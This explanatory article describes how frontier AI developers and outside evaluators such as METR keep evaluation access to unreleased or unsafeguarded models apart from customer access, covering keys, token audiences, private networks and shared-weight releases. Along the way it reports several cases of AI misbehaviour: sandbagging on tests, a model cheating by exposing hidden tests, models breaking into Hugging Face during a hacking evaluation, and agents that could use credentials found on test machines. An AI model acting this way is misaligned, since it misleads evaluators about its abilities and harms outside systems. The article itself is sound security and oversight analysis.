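# Keeping evaluation access and deployment access to frontier AI models separate

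## Models, configurations and the two kinds of access

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at the leading edge of current capabilities. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sell access to these models. They also test them, and let outside organisations test them, for abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Testers often need an unreleased version or one with its protections off, which customers should not have. Keeping evaluation access and deployment access separate means making sure that a customer's login does not open the testers' version, and that a tester's login opens only what the test requires.

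A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set by training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Developers save the weights at many points during training, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights to itself, and everyone else sends text to the servers that hold them and gets text back. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) distinguish the model in this sense from the system, which is the model plus its interface, its filters and whatever else surrounds it. One model can be part of many systems, and the risks differ between them.

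A configuration consists of the settings under which a developer serves a set of weights. These settings cover the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer puts before the user's text), the tools the model can use, limits on length, which outputs the caller can see, and the safeguards (anything that limits harmful use of the model).

### One request, from caller to weights

METR, an outside evaluator, routinely runs programming tasks on unreleased models. It is a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI models can carry out on their own. *LLM Proxy (Middleman)*, a manual for part of METR's software, describes the path each request takes.

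The researcher starts a harness, the program that runs the model as an agent by feeding it prompts and giving it tools. The harness sends its requests to the developer through a gateway, a service that checks who is asking and forwards the requests it permits. METR's gateway is called Middleman. In a post on how it protects confidential information, METR (2026) describes an internal network that staff can reach only after signing in through a central identity provider, with a further authorisation check on every request to a model.

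That check needs a credential, a secret or token that proves who is making the request. The most common kind is an API key, a long string of characters that a provider issues to a customer's software. The harness uses a credential with a narrower scope, which belongs to the process running the evaluation. Middleman checks this credential and then looks up the model. METR sorts models into groups, and a caller outside a model's group gets the same error as a caller who made up a model name, so nobody can find out which unreleased models METR has by guessing. If the caller is in the group, Middleman selects the developer's address and key for that model and forwards the request, so the researcher doesn't need to see the key.

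The address is an endpoint, the network location where a served model accepts requests. A second round of checks happens there, this time under the developer's control. The developer's servers read the key, check which models it covers, and pass the request to a checkpoint running under some configuration.

That configuration strongly affects what the caller gets back. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 (the safety document a developer publishes with a model) describes several layers of protection. OpenAI trains the models to be safe. Two of the three sizes, Sol and Terra, also run with classifiers, automatic detectors that monitor the model's internal activity on sensitive subjects and can intervene while it is writing an answer. A scan of certain conversations blocks unsafe output in real time, and other automated systems look for patterns across many conversations.

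Only the trained caution is stored in the model's weights. The rest is chosen when the model is served, and the developer can choose differently for two callers. Two API keys can therefore give access to the same weights but produce quite different behaviour. METR's records can include such differences in configuration. The sample model entry in the Middleman manual has one field for raw chain of thought (the model's unedited reasoning text) and another for zero data retention (an arrangement under which the developer does not keep the traffic).

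### Why evaluators need what customers do not get

In a hypothetical case, a model without safeguards completes 60 per cent of a set of attack exercises. Refusals and classifiers then stop 19 attempts in 20, spread evenly over the exercises, so the deployed product scores 3 per cent. That is a fair figure for the product on the day of the test, but it underestimates what the model can do by a factor of twenty. Anyone who finds a jailbreak (an input that gets round the safeguards), or who steals the weights and removes the refusals, gets the model that scores 60 per cent.

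*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about evaluators who can test only the commercial product. The guardrails can hide the model's full ability, and limits on the number of requests may leave too few results for a statistically meaningful answer. A worse problem is that an evaluator who first sees the model on release day cannot warn anyone before release, which is why evaluators want unreleased checkpoints. Even an early checkpoint is an imperfect stand-in, since the developer may keep changing the model and release something rather different from what the evaluator tested.

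Classifiers are the easiest safeguards to remove because they run outside the model's weights. From 2 to 9 April 2026, SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, had access to two pre-release checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the API's biological content filter disabled. The model beat every human expert's score on SecureBio's question-and-answer tests of expert biology, and its results on agentic tasks were strong but less conclusive. Disabling the API filter does not remove any refusals trained into the weights, however.

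Removing those takes a different set of weights. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a helpful-only model as one that developers have trained further so that it answers any request, including harmful ones. OpenAI gave such a model to a panel of biology experts, who worked through their own scenarios from start to finish and judged how far a motivated beginner could get with the answers. They could have learned little about this from a model that kept refusing. Organisations that tested GPT-5 for cyber and biological risk ran it both with and without mitigations. The gap between two such runs gives a rough measure of how much effect the safeguards have.

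Evaluators also want access to the model's chain of thought, because it helps them interpret scores. A low score might mean that the model could not do the task, that it declined, or that it held back on purpose because it noticed the test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI gave several testers direct access to the reasoning text so that they could look for this. Scores can also be misleadingly high. In June, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol with API access to the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought. It estimated the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated often, for example by putting code in interim submissions that revealed a task's hidden tests, and a pass rate alone would not have shown this. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted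 as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR does not treat either number as a robust measurement, and it does not say how much of the cheating it caught by reading the chain of thought.

Some tests need the safeguards on. Hurel and colleagues list safeguard testing, which asks whether the protections hold under attack, alongside tests of dangerous capability, of a model's propensity to misbehave, and of how much it helps human wrongdoers. A safeguard test run by mistake on a version without classifiers is useless. The same evaluator may therefore need both configurations in one week, and has to know which one each key gives access to.

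Access without safeguards is still the exception. OpenAI says that by default it gives testers models that are production-ready or meant for the public, and gives deeper access only when the evaluation needs it. Brundage and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside access is often limited to sending prompts and reading answers, for a short time and at the developer's discretion. They think serious auditing may need more, including purpose-built testing endpoints and model variants with reduced mitigations.

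More access of that kind means more credentials that unlock dangerous capabilities. Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to help with a cyberattack. They grade access from AL1 to AL3, largely by how far the evaluator can see inside the model. These grades do not rank danger, though they are easy to misread that way. The paper's table puts both helpful-only models and disabled classifiers under black-box access, the shallowest kind, so an evaluator who cannot see the weights may still have the access a criminal would most want.

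### Who reaches which version

Four settings matter for the separation, two for testing and two for use.

| Setting | Who calls the model | What they usually reach |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | The developer's own staff and automated tests | Any checkpoint, often without safeguards |
| Third-party evaluation | An organisation other than the developer | A selected checkpoint, sometimes with fewer safeguards or with raw chain of thought |
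| Restricted deployment | Customers or partners whom someone has approved by name | A working model that the public cannot use |
| General deployment | Anyone who signs up and accepts the terms | The released model with its production safeguards |

Internal evaluation has the fewest barriers between people and weights. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* notes that researchers who evaluate models often work with helpful-only variants, and it lists among the dangers a malicious employee and an intruder who gains an employee's access. Companies also use unreleased models for their own coding and research. This is deployment rather than testing, but it can involve the same people and checkpoints, which blurs the distinction between evaluation access and deployment access from the start.

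Third-party evaluators have mostly worked from outside AI companies, through an API. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is not enough. By the time outsiders see a final checkpoint, the company may already have used the model internally for months, and much of the risk lies in the monitoring and procedures around the model, which evaluators cannot examine through an API. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants evaluators to work inside developers with employee-level access.

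In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. By OpenAI's account in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, these can cover checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo and choose which staff its assessors speak to. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), judges that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. Those limits weaken the assessors' independence, but they help keep evaluation and deployment access separate, because an assessor with an employee's access would hold credentials for far more than one endpoint.

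GPT-5.6 is an example of restricted deployment. OpenAI released it over several weeks, and Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-5.6* that access was at first limited to a list of users approved by the White House. These users used the model for their own purposes rather than testing it for OpenAI.

Evaluation also continues after release. Hurel and colleagues distinguish evaluation before deployment, typically on development checkpoints, from evaluation of models already in use, which is done to catch new risks or confirm that the safeguards still hold. Testers and customers may then be calling the same weights at the same time.

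### Three crossings to prevent

The most obvious failure is that a deployment credential gives access to an evaluation configuration. A paying customer, or someone who has stolen a customer's key, could find the right address or model name and use a helpful-only version of the model, or one without its classifiers, without needing a jailbreak. If the developer has also reduced monitoring to protect the evaluator's confidentiality, the misuse may go unnoticed for some time.

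An evaluator's credential can also open a restricted deployed model. Evaluators often work with several developers at once, and with models at different stages, which makes their keys harder to manage. A key that a developer issued in June for testing a checkpoint might still work in July, when the finished model has been released only to approved partners. The evaluator was authorised to test the model but not to use it as a partner does, and anyone who stole the key could use the model without being an approved partner. Hurel and colleagues include both credential compromise and access persistence among their seven categories of security risk. METR (2026), in a post on its own security, puts keys to public models in one class and keys to hidden chain of thought, non-public models or models without production safeguards in a more sensitive class. A footnote adds models under government access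 restrictions to the more sensitive class. METR acknowledges in the same footnote that the scheme is simplified and that finer gradations, such as models open only to customers who have proved their identity, are becoming more important.

In the remaining kind of crossing, the caller is authorized, but the model gets out of its test environment. An agent under test has tools, some network access and often a few credentials, and it may use them to reach outside systems. OpenAI's models did this in July 2026, when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites that incident as one reason for strengthening containment throughout training.

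Separating evaluation access from deployment access mainly means controlling who may call a model, so it mainly concerns the customer's key and the evaluator's key. Containing an agent is a larger subject with its own methods, but it matters here when the evaluation and deployment environments (the accounts, networks and servers on each side) share something, such as a login service, a software store or a key that works in both. An agent that finds such a key on its test machine can do whatever the key permits, including calling models that nobody meant it to reach.

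## How separate keys, addresses and networks work

Nothing in an ordinary API key restricts it to one environment, so servers in the other environments have to reject it. A developer that wants to keep evaluation and deployment separate has to set up these checks, preferably several that would each reject a wrong request, so that forgetting one doesn't expose a model. The usual guide is least privilege, the rule that a credential permits only what its holder's task needs.

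### Accounts and key issuers

A key issuer is the service that creates credentials and keeps the records gateways use to recognise them. If a developer runs one issuer for its commercial API and another for evaluation, the evaluation gateway has no record of customers' keys and rejects them as it would any random string. This works without a rule that excludes customers, which makes separate issuers one of the sturdier layers.

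The issuers also need to run in separate accounts. Cloud providers let a company divide its servers and administrators among several accounts. If both issuers run in one account, an administrator who manages customer keys can probably also create evaluator keys, and so can anyone who takes over that administrator's login. The Georgia Technology Authority's *Separate Production and Development Environments*, a standard for the US state's computer systems, requires different passwords and logon procedures for production and test environments.

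Separate issuers don't stop a thief from using an evaluator's stolen key at the evaluation endpoint, where it is valid. They also don't help when a team uses one credential for several jobs. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, lists this habit among the risks of "non-human identities", the accounts and keys that software uses to identify itself. The Hacker News' *OWASP NHI Top 10* (2025) explains that sharing one service account among applications is convenient, but a single leak then exposes all of them. An evaluator that tested three developers' models through one account would have that problem. *Baseline Security Controls*, a list for AI systems from the research organisation RAND, recommends giving each application a unique token with minimum access to the model.

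### Tokens that name their destination

Some developers will want a single issuer, because it is easier to supervise credentials that are created and cancelled in one place. Each credential then has to specify whether it is for the evaluation system or the deployment system.

OAuth 2.0, a standard that many online services use to give software limited access, has a token field called the audience, which names the server the token is meant for. The issuer fills in this field, adds an expiry time and cryptographically signs the whole token. The receiving server checks the signature and refuses the request if the audience doesn't match its own name. If a caller edits the audience field, the signature is no longer valid. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, January 2025), the internet engineers' current advice, recommends that issuers restrict each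 token to one server, or to a small set if that is not feasible. It requires the receiving server to check the audience on every request.

Allowing an access token to work on a small set of servers is reasonable for most businesses. But a frontier developer could follow this advice and still lose the separation if it issues a token that is valid for both the restricted endpoint and the evaluation endpoint.

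An audience field also has no effect unless the server checks it. *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists among common failures applications that receive tokens but never check them, often because of a bug or a wrong setting. This is hard to notice in daily use because every legitimate request still succeeds.

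Token theft needs a different remedy, because an ordinary token works for whoever presents it. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend tying each token to its sender, who must prove possession of a secret that is not sent with the token. Someone who only copies the token from a log file then cannot use it, but someone who controls the machine where the secret is stored still can, and an agent under test may have that control.

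### Addresses and private networks

Each environment can have its own hostname, the readable name of a server, and sensitive environments can be placed on a private network that can't be reached from the public internet. Cloud companies sell such networks as virtual private clouds. A customer outside the network can't open a connection even with the right address and a working key, because the connection is blocked before any key is checked.

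A separate hostname gives much weaker protection without the private network, even if it is long and random. Web servers prove their identity with certificates, and the organisations that issue these certificates record them in public logs so that site owners can spot forgeries. These certificate transparency logs usually contain the hostname, so anyone can watch for new hostnames. METR suspects that the thief who took one of its API keys in March 2026 found the exposed machine through logs like these. A certificate that covers every name under a domain keeps the individual name out of the log, but addresses leak in other ways. Lodderstedt and colleagues mention that browser histories, proxy servers and operating systems can store them.

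Besides being hard to keep secret, an address does not identify the caller, so a server that relies on it cannot distinguish testers from strangers. Because all the testers share the address, the developer cannot revoke it for one of them without moving everyone else to a new one. An obscure name may still reduce random scanning, but it should not count as a check between a caller and a model.

A private network gives little protection against anything already inside it. Third-party evaluators need access, perhaps through a virtual private network (VPN, an encrypted connection that places a distant computer on the internal network), and anyone who takes over an evaluator's laptop can use the same connection. An agent under test is inside from the start. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* compares a trusted area of a network to the part of an airport past the security checkpoint, where everyone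 counts as trusted. The checkpoint cannot apply rules to people who have already passed it, so NIST wants the trusted area behind each checkpoint to be as small as possible. Being on the internal network should not by itself give a caller access to anything, and permission to use one resource should not include access to another.

NIST's API guidelines apply this to individual servers. The server that runs the model should verify which software is calling and whether it is allowed to, then do the same for the user on whose behalf the software acts, over an encrypted connection. These checks matter more for evaluation than for most internal systems, because the behaviour of the program using the network is what is being tested.

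The guidelines also describe "shadow" APIs, which staff create for debugging or testing, often without the normal security review, and "zombie" APIs, which stay online after they have been replaced. An evaluation endpoint that engineers set up in a hurry for a two-week test could easily become both.

### Which models a key may call

A caller may belong in the evaluation environment but have no reason to use most of the models there, so each credential has a list of permitted models. METR uses groups of models for this purpose.

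The list works best when the gateway refuses by default, turning down any request without a matching entry. If the list instead named forbidden models and left everything else open, each new checkpoint would be open until somebody remembered to forbid it. A missing entry on a list of permitted models also gets noticed, because an evaluator cannot start work and complains, whereas nobody complains about a model that someone forgot to forbid.

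NIST's API guidelines distinguish three faults in such checks: the check may be missing, examine the wrong thing, or be too coarse. A gateway has the second fault if it examines the harness's permissions instead of the researcher's, and every researcher then gets access to whatever the harness can reach. The developer cannot correct this from its side if all of the evaluator's traffic arrives under one key.

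NIST's example of a check that is too coarse is one that lets a caller see an object containing internal debugging information the caller should not see. Hidden chain of thought is very similar, because a customer may be entitled to a model's answers but not to the raw reasoning behind them. The list therefore has to cover outputs as well as model names.

### Expiry and revocation

Short lifetimes and revocation keep a key from working after its evaluation ends. A short-lived key expires after minutes or hours. The harness then has to ask the issuer for another, and the issuer can refuse if the evaluation has ended. Revocation cancels a key before it expires.

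Separate keys, addresses and networks depend on each other. Some gateways look up every key in the issuer's records, so they can reject a revoked key at its next request. Others check a token's signature themselves, which is faster but doesn't detect revocation. If the issuer revokes a one-hour token after ten minutes, these gateways will still accept it for another fifty. A 90-day token could keep working for nearly three months after it is revoked.

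If a key has no expiry date, somebody has to remember to cancel it, and owners often fail to. Aembit's *OWASP’s Top Security Risks for Non-Human Identities and How to Address Them* cites a 2026 report by the security company GitGuardian on keys and passwords that programmers had left in public code. Of those exposed in 2022, 64 per cent still worked in early 2026. Both firms sell remedies for this problem, and keys in public code may be more neglected than an evaluator's. Even so, the figure is high, given that the owners had good reason to cancel what they had exposed. METR reports that it has shortened the life of its credentials since attackers targeted it in 2026, and that it now monitors for unusual use of API keys.

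Short-lived tokens are harder to use in long tests. An agent that works for many hours will outlast a token that expires after one hour, so its machine needs a longer-lived credential to obtain new tokens, and that credential becomes the target for theft.

### Nine pairings of keys and endpoints

A hypothetical developer runs three environments. General deployment serves Model A to anyone who signs up. Restricted deployment serves the newer Model B, with all its safeguards, to approved partners. The evaluation environment serves Model B without classifiers. Each environment has its own credential: a customer key, a partner key and an evaluator key, respectively.

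Three keys and three endpoints make nine pairings. Each key should work at its own endpoint, and the developer's systems must refuse the other six pairings.

Some mismatches between key and endpoint are more dangerous than others. A customer key that worked at the evaluation endpoint would give any member of the public the newest model without its classifiers. A partner key that worked there would be almost as bad, since the developer approved the partner to use the model with safeguards on. An evaluator key that worked at the restricted endpoint would let the evaluator's staff, or a thief, use a model that the developer meant for named partners. A partner or evaluator key that worked at the general endpoint would give its holder nothing they couldn't get by signing up, but there are still two reasons to refuse it. A sensitive key that also works on public servers will end up in more scripts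 and logs, and an evaluator could accidentally send requests to the wrong endpoint and mistake Model A's results for Model B's.

Take the worst pairing and follow it. A customer sends the customer key to the evaluation endpoint and asks for Model B.

The caller first needs the hostname. Assume that it was in a certificate log.

A connection from the public internet fails because there is no route to the private network, so in most cases no server receives the key. But the caller could already be inside the network, either as an intruder on an employee's laptop or as an agent under test that has come across a customer key.

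The evaluation gateway rejects the key because it isn't in the evaluation issuer's records. To show what the later checks add, we can assume the gateway also accepts keys from the deployment issuer.

The gateway now reads the token's audience field and refuses the token because the field contains the name of the general endpoint. If a bug makes the gateway skip this step, it goes on to check the expiry time, and the token passes. The customer has paid and the key is current, so neither expiry nor revocation prevents the key from being used at the wrong endpoint.

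The gateway then checks the evaluation environment's list of permitted models. The list has no entry for the customer key, so the gateway refuses the request by default. If the gateway forwards it anyway, the server that runs Model B can check the caller's permission again and refuse the request.

Maintaining three issuers and three lists is tedious, so an operator might merge them. The table shows which checks still block each wrong pairing under different arrangements. It assumes that the caller is already on the right network and requests the model served at that endpoint. The merged list records which models each key may access, but not where the key may be used.

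| Key and endpoint | Everything separate | One shared issuer | One shared list | Shared issuer and list, audience ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer key, restricted | Issuer, audience, list | Audience, list | Issuer, audience, list | List |
| Customer key, evaluation | Issuer, audience, list | Audience, list | Issuer, audience, list | List |
| Partner key, general | Issuer, audience, list | Audience, list | Issuer, audience, list | List |
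| Partner key, evaluation | Issuer, audience, list | Audience, list | Issuer, audience | None |
| Evaluator key, general | Issuer, audience, list | Audience, list | Issuer, audience, list | List |
| Evaluator key, restricted | Issuer, audience, list | Audience, list | Issuer, audience | None |

A shared issuer removes one reason for refusal from all six pairings, but every pairing is still refused if the other checks work. A shared permission list affects fewer pairings, but the effects are more serious. The partner and the evaluator both have permission for Model B, and a shared list no longer records that their permissions apply in different environments. If the issuer is also shared and no gateway checks a key's audience, the two keys become interchangeable.

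The last column gets worse when the developer releases Model B to the public. Staff correctly add Model B to the customer key's entry, but because all environments share one list, that entry also satisfies the evaluation gateway. The customer key now gives access to the version without classifiers. The partner and evaluator keys start working at the general endpoint for the same reason, so all six wrong pairings now work, even though nobody has changed the access rules for evaluation. The developer could block them again either by having the gateways check the audience or by having each entry in the list name the environment together with the model.

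### METR's arrangement

METR's published security measures, as of February 2026, begin with single sign-on, the central login in front of its internal network. This login accepts only FIDO2, which uses a cryptographic key held on a device, so a fake login page has no password to collect. Most services also accept logins only from devices METR has already approved.

Researchers use that login to connect to the VPN, which they need to reach the model endpoints, which are inside private cloud networks. A token for METR's proxy (the gateway described earlier) should therefore be of little use to someone who copies it from a researcher's machine but can't connect to the VPN.

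At METR, only researchers who work on a model's evaluation can generate or read its outputs. When a developer gives METR access to an unreleased model, METR generates an animal codename for it, such as "playful-panda", and staff use that name even when both people in a conversation know which model it is. For each evaluation, METR also makes a secret copy of its agent and analysis code that only the people involved can access. METR grants and removes most permissions through its normal procedures and uses periodic reviews to catch what those procedures miss.

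Codenames limit what an eavesdropper learns, and they make it harder for an intruder who finds a list of them to tell which model to target. But like obscure addresses, they don't control who can access a model.

METR's two classes of key belong to a wider scheme of four data categories, in rising order of sensitivity.

| Category | Data | Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Transcripts and results that anyone can read | None listed |
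| Generic model access | Unpublished results and outputs from public models | API keys for public models |
| Sensitive model access | Results and outputs from private models, or with hidden chain of thought | API keys for hidden chain of thought, non-public models or models without production safeguards |
| Highly sensitive information | Architectures, training processes, release dates, internal incidents | None listed |

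Information barriers apply to the lower two rows, while researchers who need only the upper two face fewer restrictions. It makes sense to put outputs next to keys, because a transcript from a model without safeguards may contain the answer the safeguards are meant to prevent.

METR's two categories of key nearly match the split between evaluation and deployment access, but they rank keys by sensitivity rather than by where they work. A key that reveals the hidden reasoning of a public model falls in the same category as a key to an unreleased model with its safeguards off, although the damage from losing them would be very different. The proxy's permission check has to keep those two apart. METR also has to judge borderline cases. For example, it counts public models as generic even when the developer has agreed to keep none of the traffic.

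A published design like this is good evidence of which dangers METR had in mind and which checks it decided to build, and a reader could fault the design if it had no audience or permission check. It is weaker evidence that the checks run. METR dates the measures in its post and says they may change. METR has also obtained a SOC 2 Type I certification, which is an accountant's standard for service companies. Type I covers whether the controls are suitably designed on a given date, and a separate Type II report covers whether they operated over a period of months.

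METR later disclosed two security lapses that illustrate the difference. The key stolen in March was on a researcher's personal cloud machine, which was outside the arrangement, and some sensitive model outputs had ended up in a database meant for less sensitive ones. An organisation that publishes its lapses is probably no worse at security than one that doesn't.

METR's proxy controls which of its researchers may use a key, but only the developer controls what the key gives access to. Someone who steals the key can bypass the proxy by calling the developer directly. If the developer's restricted endpoint accepts evaluator keys, METR cannot block that request, however well it runs its own systems.

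### General security standards

Organisations separated test systems from live ones long before frontier models existed, and the standards reflect their concerns. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) is a catalogue of controls that US federal agencies use. Its most recent release, 5.2.0 of August 2025, left the entry on separate test environments unchanged. Under that entry, organisations test changes in a separate environment before applying them to the live one. The separation may be physical or logical (enforced by software on shared machines), and organisations that choose logical separation must determine how strong the mechanism needs to be. The separation should be enough to prevent test activity from affecting the live system and live information from accidentally reaching the test system.

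The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, requires organisations to separate and secure their development, test and production environments. The control's wording, given in Cloudaware's *8.31 Separation of development, test and production environments*, does not specify a method. According to ISMS.online's summary, the accompanying guidance suggests separate virtual and physical environments for production as one effective way to do this.

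Both standards aim to protect the live system from failures in the test system. With frontier models, the test system also needs protecting, because the evaluation environment can hold the most dangerous configuration the developer runs, while the public product is safer. A company could meet NIST's entry in full, with no test ever disturbing its live service, and still accept a customer's key in the evaluation environment.

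The same NIST catalogue also says that test configurations should mirror live ones as far as practicable, so that the results represent the live system. This suits tests of safeguards but not tests of dangerous capabilities, which deliberately depart from the live configuration. Under a more useful entry, organisations should set systems to the most restrictive mode that their work allows, and document and approve every deviation. Serving a model without classifiers is such a deviation, and the record of who approved it and until when would be a sensible basis for the evaluator key's permissions and expiry date.

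Zero trust applies better here because it doesn't assume which side is dangerous. Every request to every resource needs authorisation, whether a customer is requesting the evaluation endpoint or an evaluator is requesting the restricted one. NIST acknowledges that its zero trust principles are ideals and that an organisation may not be able to implement all of them fully.

OWASP's list comes closest to the failures in the nine pairings, perhaps because it covers keys and service accounts rather than data centers. Its ten headings, which *OWASP Non-Human Identities Top 10 ja* gives in English beside an unofficial Japanese translation, include improper offboarding, excessive privileges, long-lived secrets, poor isolation between environments and reuse of one identity, all of which have counterparts among the layers above. On isolation, The Hacker News describes test identities "bleeding into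 production" and cites the attack by Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state-backed group that got into Microsoft's corporate systems through a test account. An evaluator's key that opens a restricted deployed model is a failure in the same direction, from test to production.

The list also covers people who use a program's credential for manual work. In an evaluation, a researcher might use the harness's key to try a few prompts by hand. The researcher may well have permission to use the model, but the logs contain only the harness's name. If somebody later misuses the key, neither the evaluator nor the developer can easily tell who did it.

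## When the same weights serve evaluation and deployment

The hypothetical Model B had two endpoints. The one for approved partners had safeguards, and the one for evaluators had no classifiers. If both endpoints run the same checkpoint, the tested version differs from the deployed one only in its configuration and the route a request takes.

Evaluation access and deployment access are harder to separate when both use the same weights. A developer can keep a dangerous research model off its public servers altogether, but if the deployed model has the same weights as the one being evaluated, the public servers already hold the dangerous capabilities. Only the safeguards around the model prevent customers from using them.

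### One model released as two

Anthropic released such a pair in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 is for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 went first to a small group of approved organisations that defend important software. Anthropic's announcement describes Mythos as the same underlying model as Fable with the safeguards lifted in some areas. That wording would allow for some extra training on one side, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) specifies that the two have the same underlying weights.

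Fable's extra safeguards are classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and building frontier AI, as well as attempts at distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. For cybersecurity, a probe monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which helps decide whether to block it. When a request is blocked in Anthropic's apps, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. Through the main API, a blocked request by default returns only the reason it was blocked, but customers can opt in to the fallback. Anthropic reports that more than 95 per cent of Fable sessions involve no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable performs effectively as well as Mythos.

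Performance on the cyber tests depends heavily on the configuration. In one test, a model is given a collection of crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine and must turn one into a working exploit. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 trials (88.4 per cent), compared with 8.8 per cent for Opus 4.8. Anthropic published no capability scores for Fable on these tests, because the classifiers fire so consistently that Fable performs almost identically to Opus 4.8. If a Fable customer's requests reached the Mythos configuration by mistake, the customer would go from a model that rarely succeeds at this task to one that usually does, with no change in the weights.

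Opus 4.8 scores close to Mythos 5 on CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known software vulnerabilities from a description. Opus 4.8 completed 78.1 per cent of the tasks and Mythos 5 completed 83.8 per cent. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) therefore seems to overstate the gap when it reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests that Fable hands over.

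The two product names also don't reliably identify the configurations. Anthropic planned to give some biology researchers the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cyber safeguards. The announcement calls this configuration Fable 5 in one passage and groups it under Mythos 5 in another. In September, Anthropic released the successors Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which again shared the same weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that pair describes Mythos 5.1 as having more permissive safeguards for vetted customers, but none in Anthropic's own tests.

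If a list of permitted models identifies an entry only as "Mythos 5.1", it would therefore not distinguish an approved biologist from an internal tester. The entry would also have to name the safeguards. Some customers use Mythos 5.1 only through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches. Their credentials should give them access to Claude Security but not direct access to the model.

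### Three serving arrangements

Anthropic's descriptions of the pair cover weights and safeguards, not servers. Nachez, in *Same model, different safeguards*, reports that an Anthropic engineering post describes the containment layer as a configuration overlay, applied when the model runs and separate from the weights. That would fit equally well with one group of servers that switches safeguards on and off for each request or two groups that hold the same weights. A developer can also train a separate variant for evaluation, such as a helpful-only model, whose weights then differ from the deployed model's. The table assumes that this variant runs on its own servers.

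| | One group of servers, safeguards set per request | Separate servers, same weights | Separately trained variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Can give a customer the model without classifiers | Does the same, but only if the request also gets into the evaluation environment | Can give a customer a model without classifiers or trained refusals |
| Stolen evaluator key | Works from anywhere if the endpoint is public | Needs a way into the evaluation network | Needs the same way in, but opens a more compliant model |
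| Stolen weight file | Gives the thief the model behind both roles | Gives the thief the same model, with more places to steal it from | Gives the thief a model that already answers harmful requests, if the file is the variant's |
| Main cost | Complicated software | Servers that are idle between tests | Extra training as well as extra servers |
| How far results carry over | Furthest, if testers know the exact settings | Nearly as far, if the software matches | Less far, because training may have changed the model |

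When evaluators and customers share one group of servers, the gateway checks the key and attaches a configuration to the request, and the server applies it. Every production server then needs a way to turn its safeguards off. If the configuration is missing, the safer default is to leave the safeguards on and require explicit permission to remove them. An evaluator whose configuration is missing will then get a misleadingly weak model. In the Firefox test, an evaluator who had unknowingly used Fable with its fallback would have measured something close to Opus 4.8 and underestimated the capability of the shared weights by a factor of ten. Turning the safeguards off by default would be worse, because a customer whose configuration was missing would get the dangerous version.

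The setting also has to stay in place for the whole session. In ExploitBench, which tests the ability to exploit flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, each attempt can run for 300 turns. Fable's cyber safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. A server that lost the setting after the first few requests would often have stopped applying the safeguards before there was anything to flag.

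Separate servers avoid some of this, because the developer can give the public ones software that cannot turn the safeguards off, whatever settings a customer attaches to a request. To use the model without safeguards, the customer would have to reach a different server, past the keys, network barriers and lists already described. The benefit is smaller if both groups of servers run the same software and differ only in a setting read at startup, because a public server that started with the wrong setting would serve all its customers without safeguards until somebody noticed.

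The extra hardware can be expensive. Suppose one running copy of a model needs 16 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, and evaluators keep it busy for three hours a day. On shared servers, they use an eighth of one copy's time, equivalent to two chips running all day. A separate installation occupies all 16 chips all day unless staff shut it down between tests.

Staff also have to keep the two installations alike. They can confirm that both hold the same weights by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the files. This does not check the serving software, which may be a newer version on one side or use a different numerical precision. Such differences can slightly change a model's answers.

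A test of the model can also miss how the product behaves, even when both use the same weights. Because Fable and Mythos share weights, Anthropic inferred that they would have similar tendencies to misbehave, and it ran its main behavioural audit, about 2,900 simulated investigations, on Mythos without the extra safeguards. It then ran a lighter audit of about 440 investigations with production classifiers on, focused on attempts to misuse the model. More than half of those conversations switched from Fable to Opus 4.8, so much of the behaviour attributed to Fable came from a different model. Anthropic acknowledges that its main results do not capture the effect of the safeguards and the switching.

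An advantage of a separately trained variant is that no setting on the production servers can make them serve it, as long as they never hold its weights. A mistake could still disable the production model's classifiers, but its trained refusals would remain.

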